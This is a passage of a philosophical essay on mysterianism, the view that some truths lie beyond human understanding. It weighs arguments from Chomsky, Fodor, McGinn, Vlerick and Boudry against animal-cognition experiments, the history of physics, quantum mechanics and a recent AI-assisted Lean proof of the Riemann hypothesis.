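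Chomsky defends the third premise with a comparison to the gut, whose nervous system has about 100 million nerve cells in the small intestine alone. Nobody objects to the idea that heredity determines what the gut can and cannot do. He thinks people who object to the same idea about the brain are guilty of "methodological dualism", the habit of studying the mind by different rules from the rest of the body. He is right that biology gives no reason to exempt cognition. It would be strange if rats could never learn a maze based on prime numbers but humans had no comparable gaps. Yet even the gut's limits depend on what help it gets. For example, cooking lets people eat kidney beans, which are poisonous raw.

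So the first conclusion, that human cognitive abilities have limits, is reasonable for an unaided mind. Vlerick, who rejects the argument as a whole, calls limits of this kind uncontroversial. He objects to the last step, arguing that Chomsky confuses a representation with the thing it represents. Suppose that one creature locates points in space by numerical coordinates, and another by dividing space into frames, then each frame into smaller frames, and so on. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can pick out the same points as precisely as the first.

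One of Chomsky's own examples from grammar supports Vlerick. If someone says "they asked if the mechanics fixed the cars", an English speaker can ask "how many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" but not "how many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Chomsky says the thought behind the second question is perfectly fine, but the speaker has to express it in a more roundabout way. Limits on human thinking might work in the same way, so that people could reach some theories only by clumsy routes, while another mind could reach them directly.

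Human limits might be more serious than those in Vlerick's example, which compares two systems of equal power. A creature that had only whole-number coordinates could locate infinitely many points but would miss all those in between. Chomsky makes a similar point against Deutsch when he says that infinite is not the same as limitless. Vlerick's example shows that limits on thought need not put any part of the world out of reach, but it does not show that human limits are of this kind. Since the premises of Chomsky's argument are compatible with either kind of limit, its last step is not a truism.

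To show that the mind's limits create a mystery worth worrying about, Chomsky would have to show that they exclude some truth altogether, rather than just making people approach it by another route. He would also have to show that this truth matters. Even then, he would not have shown that any particular question is a mystery. Jacob makes this last point about the book, and Chomsky largely accepts it. He does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries, though he thinks experiments might help to locate the boundary.

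Chomsky's candidates for permanent mysteries include consciousness, voluntary action and the creative use of language, by which he means our ability to say new things that suit a situation but aren't caused by it. He usually claims only that these "could be" permanent mysteries. He argues that science has theories of determined events and of random events, and that free choices may be neither. Jacob points out that people may feel free without being so, a possibility Chomsky seems reluctant to explore. In that case, science would only need to explain why people feel free.

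Chomsky's argument gives the biologist a reason not to assume she will succeed. He thinks a "differently structured intelligence" might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people cannot solve them, and her learner might be roughly such an intelligence. But the argument cannot identify any particular mystery, so she cannot use it to conclude that the learner's way of grouping tissue samples is one.

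### Fodor's epistemic boundedness

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation significantly constrains the beliefs it can entertain. He argued that any theory of the mind has to give it some built-in structure, because unstructured objects such as bricks do not have beliefs or learn. He found it hard to see how a theory could do this without implying that the mind could not entertain some beliefs.

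Chomsky likes to say that people are organisms, not angels. Fodor's argument would apply to machines too, and to angels if their minds had any structure. The biologist's learner would be bounded just as she is. Its bounds might differ from hers, so each might be able to think things the other could not.

The argument depends heavily on the word "significant". Vlerick takes a significant constraint to be one that blocks true and non-trivial beliefs, and he replies to Fodor as he does to Chomsky, that structure implies constraints but the constraints may not be significant. An example in Fodor's own book supports Vlerick's reply. Fodor describes two machines that can both add, one in a single basic operation, perhaps by measuring voltages, and the other through a series of smaller steps. Despite this difference, they can run exactly the same programs. Fodor also mentions that even a Turing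 machine has some architecture, yet a universal one can do the work of all the others. A machine with a definite structure therefore does not always have a narrower range than its rivals. Fodor doubted that anyone really thinks the brain is much like a Turing machine, but his argument would depend on that difference.

Fodor was more cautious than the label "boundedness" suggests. Vlerick reports that Fodor said he could not see how any remotely plausible theory of the mind could guarantee that the mind is unbounded. This puts the burden of proof on people like Deutsch, who claim such a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that there is anything humans cannot think.

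Fodor had in mind hypotheses that a mind cannot express with its stock of concepts, and his views on how people learn concepts made him think that this stock could not really grow. André Kukla, in *Epistemic boundedness* (1993), adds limits of syntax, abduction and implementation. For example, a mind might have all the concepts in a hypothesis but be unable to combine them, be able to state the hypothesis but never think of it, or run out of memory halfway through. Kukla also compares the limits of individuals with those of societies. The difference matters to the biologist because teachers can suggest hypotheses to her and she can store them on paper, though neither will help if she lacks a concept and has no means of acquiring it.

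Fodor did fear that science might fail in one area, the study of general thought. He thought the mind contains modules, largely innate systems that each deal with one kind of information, such as speech. He doubted that general thought works this way, and said that cognitive science had made almost no progress in explaining it. Perhaps, he wrote, the modular systems are the only ones "we have any serious hope of understanding". But he was discussing what makes a research strategy practicable, so he was predicting difficulty, and that prediction did not follow from his argument about structure.

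### Newton and the intelligible world

Chomsky thinks the history of physics contains a real example of people running into a limit to their understanding. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries believed that the world was a machine, like the clever devices craftsmen of the time were building, whose parts acted on each other only by contact. This "mechanical philosophy" also gave them their standard for understanding. Galileo held that a theory was intelligible only if someone could, in principle, build a device that did what the theory described.

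Newton's theory of gravity did not meet this standard. In his theory, the sun pulls on the earth across empty space, with nothing to transmit the pull. Leading physicists accused him of reviving the "occult" forces that science had just got rid of. Newton denied the charge but agreed that action at a distance was "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe in it, and he looked for another explanation for the rest of his life. The philosopher John Locke concluded that gravity was real but "inconceivable to me". Hume praised Newton for showing that nature's ultimate secrets lay in an obscurity where they "ever did and ever will remain".

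In Chomsky's account, nobody solved this problem, and later scientists just stopped worrying about it. The nineteenth-century historian Friedrich Lange wrote that people had become so used to the abstract notion of forces that they no longer saw any difficulty in it. Chomsky thinks that scientists had lowered their aims from making the world itself intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. He says people can follow Newton's equations but still can't conceive of what the equations describe.

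Hume supports Chomsky's argument less than Chomsky suggests. As Chomsky explains, Hume thought that people could be confident only of their immediate impressions, so nearly everything beyond appearances exceeded human capacity. That reasoning would apply equally to any mind that learned about the world through its senses, so it has little to do with what the human endowment in particular makes possible.

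The main objection to Chomsky's account is that the old standard was a prejudice, and that physicists were right to drop it. Handling solid objects gives people the idea that things move only when something touches them, and there was never much reason to expect planets to behave the same way. Chomsky partly accepts this, suggesting that the mechanical philosophy was close to common sense. When Thomas Nagel appeals to common sense in arguing about the mind, Chomsky tells him to abandon such appeals, as physicists did after Newton. Jacob sees a tension in this. He argues that if science should give up the demand that the world be intelligible, then scientists should disregard the mysteries of common sense and not "stare in puzzlement" at them.

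Chomsky can consistently advise scientists to drop a demand they cannot meet and still think they lost something by dropping it. But a mystery, in his later sense, must have an answer that people cannot reach, and nothing in the case of gravity suggests that there is one. Newton's critics wanted to know what pushes the planets. If nothing pushes them, the critics were asking the wrong question, and there is no hidden mechanism for a better mind to discover.

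Physicists also went further than Chomsky's account suggests. In Einstein's theory of gravity, published in 1915, matter curves the space and time around it, and changes in this curvature spread no faster than light. Gravity no longer acts across a distance with nothing in between, so the theory answers Newton's complaint in this respect. Physicists had to give up another idea that seemed built into the mind. Vlerick notes that Kant thought people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, and Einstein used mathematics to replace that idea. Chomsky could fairly reply that nobody can build a mechanical model of curved space and time either, so the world is no more intelligible in Galileo's sense than it was before. But people now have a better theory than Newton's, and they lack only a certain kind of mental picture of what it describes.

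Chomsky's history of chemistry also weakens the case for permanent mysteries. In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell remarked that chemical laws "cannot at present be reduced to physical laws", and eminent scientists of the period regarded chemistry as only a way of calculating the results of experiments. Quantum theory soon changed physics so radically that it could be unified with a chemistry that had hardly changed. Chomsky concludes that brain science may need a similar upheaval before it can be unified with the study of the mind. That is a reason to expect a long wait, but the gap between chemistry and physics had also lasted for generations, and it closed when people acquired concepts that nobody had had before.

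## What the limits of other animals show about human limits

Many mysterians support their view by comparing people with other animals. A dog will never understand electrons, and a rat will never understand prime numbers. People are animals too, so there are presumably things that people will never understand. The American writer Nicholas Carr, in Edge's *Mysterianism*, calls this the simplest and best argument for the view, and the British astronomer Martin Rees has made a similar comparison with chimpanzees. Chomsky's argument that whatever gives a mind its scope also sets its limits starts from how organisms grow. The comparison with animals starts from what people have observed of other species, and it is an induction:

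1. Every other species has concepts that it cannot acquire.
2. Humans are a species.
3. Therefore there are probably concepts that humans cannot acquire.

An induction from other animals to humans can go wrong if humans differ from them in a way that matters. Every other species lacks writing, for example, but humans have it. Carr thinks that exempting ourselves from the pattern would be "a level of human exceptionalism that seems miraculous", but humans are exceptional in plenty of ways that nobody considers miraculous. A mysterian needs some reason to think that whatever limits the concepts of other animals also limits ours.

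Even if the induction from other animals to humans were sound, it would give more support to Chomsky's claim that some questions are beyond human understanding than to McGinn's claim that consciousness is one of them. Dennett's objection to McGinn implies that prime numbers don't puzzle rats because rats cannot ask about them. The analogy therefore suggests that our own mysteries are questions that never occur to us. People have asked about consciousness for centuries, so the analogy gives little support to McGinn's claim.

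### The prime-number maze

Chomsky says it is no surprise to "discover" that a rat can never master a maze based on prime numbers, however much training it gets, because it lacks the concept. The word "discover" suggests an experiment, but he cites none. In *Noam Chomsky Is So Anti-Establishment He Disses Himself*, Horgan recounts a 1990 interview in which Chomsky said that a rat can learn to turn left at every second fork, but not at every fork whose number is prime. Horgan mentions no experiment either, and there doesn't seem to be a published one, so the maze illustrates what Chomsky expects of rats but isn't evidence for it.

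He is probably right about the rats, but the experiment would be harder to design than it sounds. In a maze with ten forks, the prime ones are the second, third, fifth and seventh, and a rat could memorise those four left turns without understanding prime numbers. An experimenter would have to train the rat on short mazes and then see which way it turned at the eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth forks of a longer one.

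A rat that failed Chomsky's maze might simply have lost count, but rats can keep track of positions fairly well. In *Numerical competence in rats*, Suzuki and Kobayashi (2000) trained rats to enter one particular box in a row. The rats could choose the fourth box out of six or twelve, and when the experimenters gradually raised the target position, the rats could choose a box beyond the tenth in a row of eighteen. This suggests that a rat's main difficulty in the maze would be with division, as one would expect if Chomsky is right that rats lack the concept of a prime number.

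Nobody seems to have tested whether a dog can understand electrons, and it is hard to imagine what the test would be. Simpler tasks that some animals can almost do are a better way to find out what kind of limits animals have.

### What training can change

In one such task, relational matching, an animal sees a pair of shapes that are either the same or different. It then sees two new pairs and gets food if it chooses the pair whose shapes are related in the same way. After seeing two triangles, for example, it should choose two squares over a circle and a star. Psychologists often treat this as a simple form of analogy because the animal has to match the relations between shapes rather than the shapes themselves.

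Some researchers used to think that only apes that had learned symbols could do this. Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, gave the task to 29 baboons without any such training, and six learned it. Five of the six could then do it with new shapes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, the baboons worked whenever they liked for about two months, and the successful ones reached 80 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50. One needed 17,900 trials and another 15,400. A year later they had to relearn the task, and these two took only 3,900 and 1,700.

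Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, had less success teaching five capuchins the concepts of same and different. When the experimenters used only a few pictures at a time, three of the monkeys learned to choose correctly, after 11,639 trials on average. None of the three could immediately do the same with new pictures, so they had probably memorised the answers. The experimenters then used hundreds of different displays. After 9,600 trials with pairs of pictures, all five monkeys were still guessing, and after another 9,600 with groups of four, they were doing hardly any better.

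The experimenters stopped training four of the monkeys at that point. They continued with the fifth, Roberta, because her pattern of errors had started to change. After 21,888 trials with groups of four, she was getting about 70 per cent right. She then scored 68 per cent on pairs, which she had failed on before, and 66 per cent on new groups of four. On the new groups where the correct answer was "same", however, she was not clearly better than chance.

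If the experimenters had treated Roberta like the others, they would have recorded a limit that she didn't have. Nobody knows whether the other four would have learned the task with as much practice as she had. Similarly, if the biologist makes no progress with her learner's concept for the first few years, that may not show a limit. But 23 of the 29 baboons failed despite practice on this scale, so it is not enough for every monkey.

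Chimpanzees' work with numerals gives a clearer example of something training has not changed. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) worked with six chimpanzees that already knew the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. The chimpanzees had to touch numerals scattered randomly on a touchscreen in ascending order. The study lasted three years and eight months, and each animal came to the testing booth on at least 477 days. Four of the six mastered the order up to 19. One, Ayumu, touched every numeral from 1 to 17 correctly in a single trial.

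These four chimpanzees were about 92 per cent accurate on runs of four consecutive numerals, whether the numerals were all below 10 or all above it. Their accuracy fell to 81 per cent on runs that included 10, far above the 4 per cent expected from guessing. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest that the chimpanzees may have ignored the first digit of numerals like 14 and 15 and relied on the order they already knew. The task tested only the order of the numerals, so it does not show that the chimpanzees knew how many things 17 stands for.

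Children take years to learn what the first few number words mean, while also learning to recite a longer list that means little to them. Then they realise that each word on the list stands for one more than the word before, and from this they can work out what the rest mean. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, reports that apes never realised this and found each new numeral as hard to learn as the one before.

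Her grey parrot, Alex, did manage a small leap of this kind. He already used the words "one" to "six" for groups of objects. Pepperberg and a colleague taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, which took almost a year, and then taught him in about two months that 7 comes after 6 and 8 after 7. They had never taught him to use those labels for groups of objects, but when they showed him seven or eight objects, he gave the right number on the first trials. This was only one bird and two numbers, whereas a child who makes the leap can go on indefinitely. But it does show that other animals may still be able to do something that our closest relatives fail to do.

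### A human break in relational thought

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed a general explanation of such differences. They argued that there is a break between human and animal minds in how they deal with relations, whereas Darwin thought the two differ only in degree. Other animals can learn how the things they perceive are related, but only humans reinterpret those relations in abstract terms and reason about the roles that things play in them. A person who sees a cat nursing a kitten and a bird feeding a chick can recognise a parent in each scene, although the scenes look very different. Penn and his colleagues thought this break affected almost every area of cognition and was too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

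They did not think relational matching was good evidence against their view, because an animal might pass the test without comparing relations. In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young had taught two baboons to match displays of sixteen pictures, which were either all the same or all different. Sixteen different pictures look much more varied than sixteen copies of one picture, so the baboons may just have matched displays by how varied they looked. The experimenters' further tests suggested that variety did play a key role. When they cut the number of pictures to two, the baboons did no better than chance.

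The later studies weaken this explanation, since some baboons and one capuchin did learn to match pairs. Truppa and colleagues conclude that monkeys can develop analogical reasoning with the right training. They may be right, but a pair of different shapes is still a little more varied than a pair of identical ones, and an animal could perhaps learn to use even this small difference. The evidence would be more convincing if a monkey could match relations between things that share no such visual pattern, like the parents in the two scenes.

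Pepperberg gives symbols a larger role than Penn and his colleagues do. She follows the psychologist David Premack, who found that apes that had learned symbols did better at analogies than other apes. If learning a few symbols can improve an animal's reasoning this much, culture may account for more of the human advantage than Penn and his colleagues allowed. But Pepperberg doubts that any other species will ever acquire every component of human language, so she too thinks there is a large gap between humans and other animals.

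This gap is a problem for the mysterian's induction. If human minds differ from animal minds only in degree, it is reasonable to expect ours to have the same sort of limits further out. But if there is a break between the two, animals' limits are much weaker evidence about our own.

### Adding machines and universal computers

Boudry and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other animals as a universal computer differs from an adding machine. An adding machine can only add, and giving it more time or more wheels for longer numbers will never enable it to sort names alphabetically. A universal computer can do both, and anything else that any ordinary computer can do, given the right instructions and enough memory.

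An engineer in 1930 might have examined every loom, cash register and adding machine in the world, found that each could do only a fixed set of jobs, and concluded that the next machine anyone built would be limited in the same way. He would have had thousands of examples and no exceptions, yet within twenty years there were general-purpose computers. They were made of ordinary materials, but they could store and follow instructions far more generally than the older machines could, and this removed a whole class of limits at once.

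This is enough to show that the mysterian's induction could have true premises and a false conclusion. It doesn't show that human brains ever went through a similar change, and Boudry and colleagues only ask us to consider the possibility. The break that Penn and his colleagues described between human and animal minds would be a natural candidate for such a change. They described human minds as coming much closer than animal minds to a system that manipulates symbols by rules, as a computer does.

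Chomsky also believes in a sudden change. He suggests that some slight rewiring of the brain gave our ancestors an operation he calls Merge, which takes two things the mind has already put together and combines them into a new one. The result can be combined again, so there is no longest thought. He thinks this became the basis for "unbounded and creative thought" and for the remarkable differences between modern humans and other animals. If so, the limits of rats are poor evidence of what people can learn. Chomsky would answer, as he does to Deutsch, that a capacity can be infinite and still have limits. This is a good answer, but it relies on his argument from biological endowment, and the comparison with rats then adds little.

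There is good evidence that humans have crossed one threshold, the ability to carry out any computation by following rules with pencil and paper. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers could get through Chomsky's maze with a bag of pebbles and one instruction. At each fork from the second onwards, she would count out as many pebbles as the fork's number and try to arrange them in equal rows, with at least two rows and at least two pebbles in each. She would turn right if she could and left if she couldn't. Twelve pebbles make three rows of four, so she would turn right at the twelfth fork, but thirteen can't be arranged this way, so she would turn left at the next. She could follow an instruction for any other rule just as well, whereas an experimenter has to train a rat on each new rule separately.

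Evidence that people have crossed a threshold in their ability to form concepts is harder to identify. One sign would be regularly going beyond the examples they learned from. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, tested this with nested sequences, in which the items pair up from the outside in, like brackets within brackets. The sentence "the mouse the cat chased ran" has this structure. Adults who practised on short sequences could continue the pattern to deeper levels of nesting than they had seen. This ability is modest compared with universality. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* explains that nested patterns belong to a less powerful class than patterns that require a universal machine.

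Many such successes in largely unrelated subjects would make a threshold more likely without proving it. A single clear failure could be more informative. If some other mind plainly had a concept, and people with good teachers, computers and plenty of time made no progress towards it, that would be strong evidence against the threshold. Slow progress would be much weaker evidence, because a mind past the threshold could still find some things very hard.

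### What evolution had reason to provide

Induction from other animals does not explain why human minds should have similar gaps. The psychologist Steven Pinker tried to explain this in 1997. In Boudry and colleagues' summary, he argues that natural selection tends to produce rough solutions to the immediate problems an organism faces, and does not favor brainpower that brings no benefit. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe in order to have children. Pinker asks why we should "ever have expected" a mind with such origins "to comprehend all mysteries".

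This is a good reason not to assume that we can understand everything, but a poor guide to what we can understand. Our ancestors did not need quantum theory either, and physicists developed it anyway. Chomsky accepts this. He told Horgan that evolution did not design people for science, and that science succeeds because of "a kind of chance convergence" between the truth about the world and the structure of our minds. If this is just luck, we should expect it to run out in some subjects. But people have also succeeded in genetics, geology and astronomy, none of which helped anyone survive on the savannah. A general ability would explain these successes more simply than a separate stroke of luck for each.

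Such an ability need not have been wasteful. Our ancestors had to track animals, make tools and deal with each other, often in unfamiliar places. One general way of learning may have required fewer resources than a separate mechanism for each job, just as one computer is cheaper than a roomful of special-purpose machines. Nobody knows whether humans evolved this way, but Pinker's point about economy does not rule it out.

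Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Nicholas Rescher, for example, held that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. This argument is no stronger than Pinker's. Our ancestors needed to make sense of the small part of the world they lived in, and they could have done so even if the rest were unintelligible to them.

Boudry and colleagues answer reasoning like Pinker's with a thought experiment that Boudry first described in The Conversation. Extraterrestrial anthropologists visit the earth 40,000 years ago to report on the prospects of its people. They find small bands of hunter-gatherers who make clever tools and know a great deal about local plants and animals, but have no writing or mathematics. The visitors reason that these creatures evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds and in weak gravity, so flat geometry is built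 into their brains. They conclude that humans will never understand the curvature of space and time unless their biology changes.

The visitors would have been wrong, because people now have a theory of curved space and time, with much the same brains. Chomsky cannot easily dispute that the brains are much the same, since he too thinks human cognitive capacity has not detectably evolved since our ancestors left Africa, 50,000 to 80,000 years ago by his estimate. The visitors would have mistaken what people could do without writing, mathematics and scientific institutions for the limit of what they could ever do.

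A mysterian might reply that we could make the same mistake about chimpanzees, since nobody watching them in a forest would guess that they could learn to put nineteen numerals in order. This is true, but the chimpanzees needed people to invent the numerals and spend years teaching them. Humans developed mathematics and physics without a teacher from another species. Chimpanzees have had the same 40,000 years and have produced nothing similar.

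A better reply for the mysterian is that the visitors' prediction was too specific. If they had said only that humans would always fail to understand something, nothing that has happened since would prove them wrong. We can list what people have come to understand, but the list will leave out any question we are unable to ask. Recent science may also be straining human understanding. Chomsky told Horgan that any well-educated person in the nineteenth century could follow the physics of the time, but that now "you've got to be some kind of freak". When Horgan asked whether science might therefore be coming to an end, Chomsky blamed boring teaching instead. Either way, some people still learn physics, so its growing difficulty looks like a soft limit.

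## Having a correct theory and grasping it

Physicists have had Newton's equations for more than three centuries, but Chomsky thinks they still cannot conceive of what the equations describe. Whether that is a failure to understand depends on which of two senses of "understand" is meant. As Vlerick and Boudry explain, a person has representational access to a part of the world if she has an accurate and connected theory of it. This is a relation between a theory and the world, so the theory would be false if the world were different enough. She has imaginative grasp of a theory if it makes intuitive sense to her. This is a relation between a theory and a mind, so the theory need not be true. A modern astronomer can understand how Ptolemy's planets circle the earth, although real planets do not.

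Vlerick and Boudry first called a permanent inability to grasp a theory "psychological closure". They later renamed it "imaginative closure" because "psychological" was too broad.

### The four combinations

A mind might have or lack each kind of understanding, which gives four combinations:

1. People can reach the true theory and can grasp it. Most people now find it easy to accept that creatures too small to see can make them ill.
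2. People cannot reach the true theory, and could not grasp it if someone handed it to them. McGinn thinks this is our position with consciousness.
3. People cannot reach the true theory but do grasp a false one. If McGinn is right, this describes a philosopher who finds it natural to think of an immaterial soul moving a body.
4. People have the true theory but cannot grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry suggest quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once.

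They also illustrate the third combination with Aristotle's physics, which people found intuitive for centuries although it was false. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn’in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, a Turkish paper that defends McGinn, objects that people were never closed to the truth about motion and just hadn't found it yet. She is right, and the mistake matters because the list confuses what people have now with what they could ever have. But the example still shows that a false theory can be intuitive.

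She also doubts that anyone really grasps the false theories of consciousness. A theory that people grasp should remove their puzzlement, and in her view neither theories of souls nor theories of brain states have done that. This may be true of most people, but McGinn complains that many philosophers are satisfied with their own theories.

### Counting the edges of a tesseract

Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as a clearer example of having a theory without intuitively grasping it. Anyone can work out how many corners, edges and faces a tesseract has by starting with a square.

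If a square slides in a direction at right angles to itself, it traces out a cube. The cube has eight corners, four from the square's starting position and four from its final position. It has twelve edges, four from each position and four drawn by the moving corners. It has six faces, one from each position and four swept out by the moving edges. If the cube then slides in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, the same reasoning gives 8 + 8 = 16 corners, 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges and 6 + 6 + 12 = 24 faces. As a check, four edges meet at each of the 16 corners and every edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

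Boudry and colleagues doubt that even mathematicians can picture a tesseract the way everyone can picture a cube. Yet someone who has followed the counting knows more than the fact that a tesseract has 32 edges. She can explain why it has them and work out that the five-dimensional version has 80, though she lacks a mental image of either shape. "Grasp" can therefore mean picturing what a theory describes or seeing how its parts depend on one another, and a person can do the second without the first.

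### From bewilderment to closure

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of switching from one sense of "understand" to the other. They quote his remark that the head "spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about consciousness and the brain. That remark describes how it feels to think about the problem. At most, it suggests that people could not grasp the answer, but McGinn concludes that they cannot reach a true theory. He also does not always treat bewilderment as a sign of closure, since he allows that the stranger parts of quantum theory may lie just within human reach.

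The charge fits some parts of what McGinn wrote in 1989 better than others. At one point, he says only that our bafflement should encourage us to explore the idea that the problem is beyond us, which is harmless. But the charge does apply to his argument that perception cannot reveal P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. That argument starts from the claim that whatever we saw in a brain, we would "always be baffled" about how it produced experience, but a property could baffle everyone who looked at it and still be P.

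Vlerick and Boudry go too far when they say that McGinn overlooks the fourth combination. He considers the suggestion that people might already have the explanation and still feel puzzled, because they know about brains through perception and about experiences through introspection. He then imagines God giving us P "on a plate" and concludes that we would no longer be puzzled. If he is right, our puzzlement shows that we don't have the explanation now, but he needs to show that we never will. He also rejects only one reason why puzzlement might remain after we have a solution, and there could be others.

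Boudry and colleagues similarly complain that Chomsky overlooks the possibility that science could advance beyond what people can comprehend. This is unfair, because Chomsky allows for it in the paper they cite. He suggests that human cognitive limits may prevent us from fitting free actions into our ideas of chance and necessity, and adds that this "would not preclude an intelligible theory" of such actions. He describes the same thing happening with gravity in his history of physics after Newton.

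If we can have a correct theory without grasping it, mysteries are much less forbidding, which is a difficulty for Chomsky. Boudry and colleagues ask whether mysterians would count the quantum world as closed to us. If so, closure doesn't prevent extremely accurate science. If not, our bewilderment at something is only weak evidence that it is closed to us.

### Whether a theory nobody grasps is understanding

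Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu offers the best defence of McGinn. She asks whether a seven-year-old who has just learned to read understands Newton's physics after reading it. Similarly, people who own books that set out scientific theories accurately and coherently do not understand the theories just by owning the books. She concludes that a person must also see how the parts of a theory explain and support each other, a condition she takes from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig. Having a correct theory without seeing these connections is not the kind of access McGinn had in mind, since he asked whether we can "know T and grasp the nature of P", where T is the theory that explains consciousness.

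Mathematicians now have an example of a correct result that nobody understands in this way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several independent checking programs accepted it within a day. Alpöge published no version for human readers. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages. So people know that the hypothesis is true and have a complete justification for it, but they cannot yet say why it is true.

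De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the main ideas that made it true. Whatever one thinks a proof should be, people who have one without grasping its main ideas lack understanding, as does the child with Newton's physics.

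This defence helps McGinn less than it seems. The child and the mathematicians don't see how the parts fit together, whereas the person who counted the tesseract's edges does and lacks only the picture. Vlerick and Boudry already say that understanding the world takes a connected web of ideas, so they could accept Kvanvig's condition and still hold that intuition is unnecessary. McGinn would then have to show that people could never follow how the parts of the true theory of consciousness fit together. People's confusion about a theory nobody has seen is little evidence of that.

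The Riemann proof is not an example of closure either, or at least it is much too early to call it one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

### Aids, walls and swamps

Boudry and colleagues think mysterians also fail to distinguish clearly between an unaided brain and an aided mind, and between hard and soft limits. Aids usually improve people's access to a theory more than their intuitive grasp of it. A climate model lets scientists work out how the oceans and the atmosphere will affect each other, but nobody who runs it gets a feel for the whole system.

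A soft limit can still be severe. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Thirteen discoveries would take 8,191 years, and twenty would take more than a million. The limit is soft because there is no last discovery. A better instrument or a new branch of mathematics could still cut the time.

The claim that people will never understand something may therefore mean that they will never have a true theory of it or that they will never grasp it intuitively. It may concern aided or unaided minds, and a hard limit or a soft one. McGinn's thesis about consciousness is the strongest version, that a hard limit keeps even aided minds from having a true theory of it. Most of the reasons people find mysterianism attractive, such as their confusion about a problem or the small size of the brain, support weaker versions.

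### Learning to think about quantum mechanics

The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, so it is a good test of whether people can improve their grasp of a theory they already have. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, and arrives a quarter of the time when either route is open alone. Quantum mechanics gives each route an amplitude, here a number of size ½, and when both routes are open, physicists add the amplitudes and square the total to get the probability that the particle arrives. If both amplitudes are +½, they add up to 1, and the particle always arrives. If one is +½ and the other −½, they add up to 0, so opening the second route stops the particle from ever arriving. Common sense suggests that it should arrive half the time in both cases. A student can learn the arithmetic in minutes and still find the result absurd.

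Boudry and colleagues describe several things that help people grasp a theory, including metaphor. "Superposition" suggests things stacked on top of each other, and "entanglement" suggests tangled string. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons as planets. Teachers still start with this comparison, show students where it fails, move on to Niels Bohr's improved version, and use that version's failures to motivate the full theory. Metaphors can also build on earlier ones. People once found it hard to believe that planets orbit the sun, and Newton made orbits easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired sideways from the top of a high mountain.

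The comparison with ordinary waves goes deeper, as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle shows. A long, steady note has a definite pitch but is spread out in space, while a sharp click has a definite place but mixes many pitches. For waves of every kind, the spread in position, Δx, and the spread in wavenumber, Δk, which measures how closely packed the waves are, obey the rule

Δx · Δk ≥ ½.

Quantum mechanics adds that a particle's momentum p equals ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying both sides by ħ gives

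Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2,

which is Heisenberg's principle. Anyone who understands why a click has no exact pitch is most of the way there.

Physicists can also write the same theory in different mathematics. The usual version uses complex numbers. Another, based on Wigner functions, uses only real numbers. It spreads something like a probability over a particle's possible positions and momenta, but some of these "probabilities" are negative. Both versions make the same predictions. A problem that seems hard to understand in one may be easier in the other, although few physicists learn the second.

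Practice helps too. A beginner has to trust the calculation even for trivial results, while an expert can often tell roughly what the answer will be before working it out, or sense that a conclusion is wrong before she can say why. Boudry and colleagues admit that even she may never find the theory completely intuitive. But if her grasp keeps improving, superposition looks more like a soft limit and is a poor example of what Vlerick and Boudry had used it to illustrate, a theory that people have but can never grasp.

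Chomsky would probably say that physicists have only got used to the theory, as they got used to gravity. Boudry and colleagues partly invite this reply, because they take comfort from older ideas that once seemed just as bizarre, such as a moving earth or solid objects that are mostly empty space. People may accept such ideas today simply because they heard them at school. But experts also use their intuition to work through problems that no textbook solves, and habit alone would not let them do that.

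A more troubling objection concerns access. Boudry and colleagues say that physicists undeniably have access to the quantum world, since their predictions are so accurate. They also say that physicists do not even try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state, and treat their descriptions as devices for producing the right probabilities. But a device can produce correct answers without giving a true account of what is going on. Quantum mechanics may be a theory whose mathematics experts grasp quite well but whose account of the world is still incomplete, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually say about it.

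### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues demand that mysterians rule out every possible combination of aids. That is reasonable to ask of McGinn, who says people will never explain consciousness, but too much to ask of Chomsky, who usually says only that they might not.

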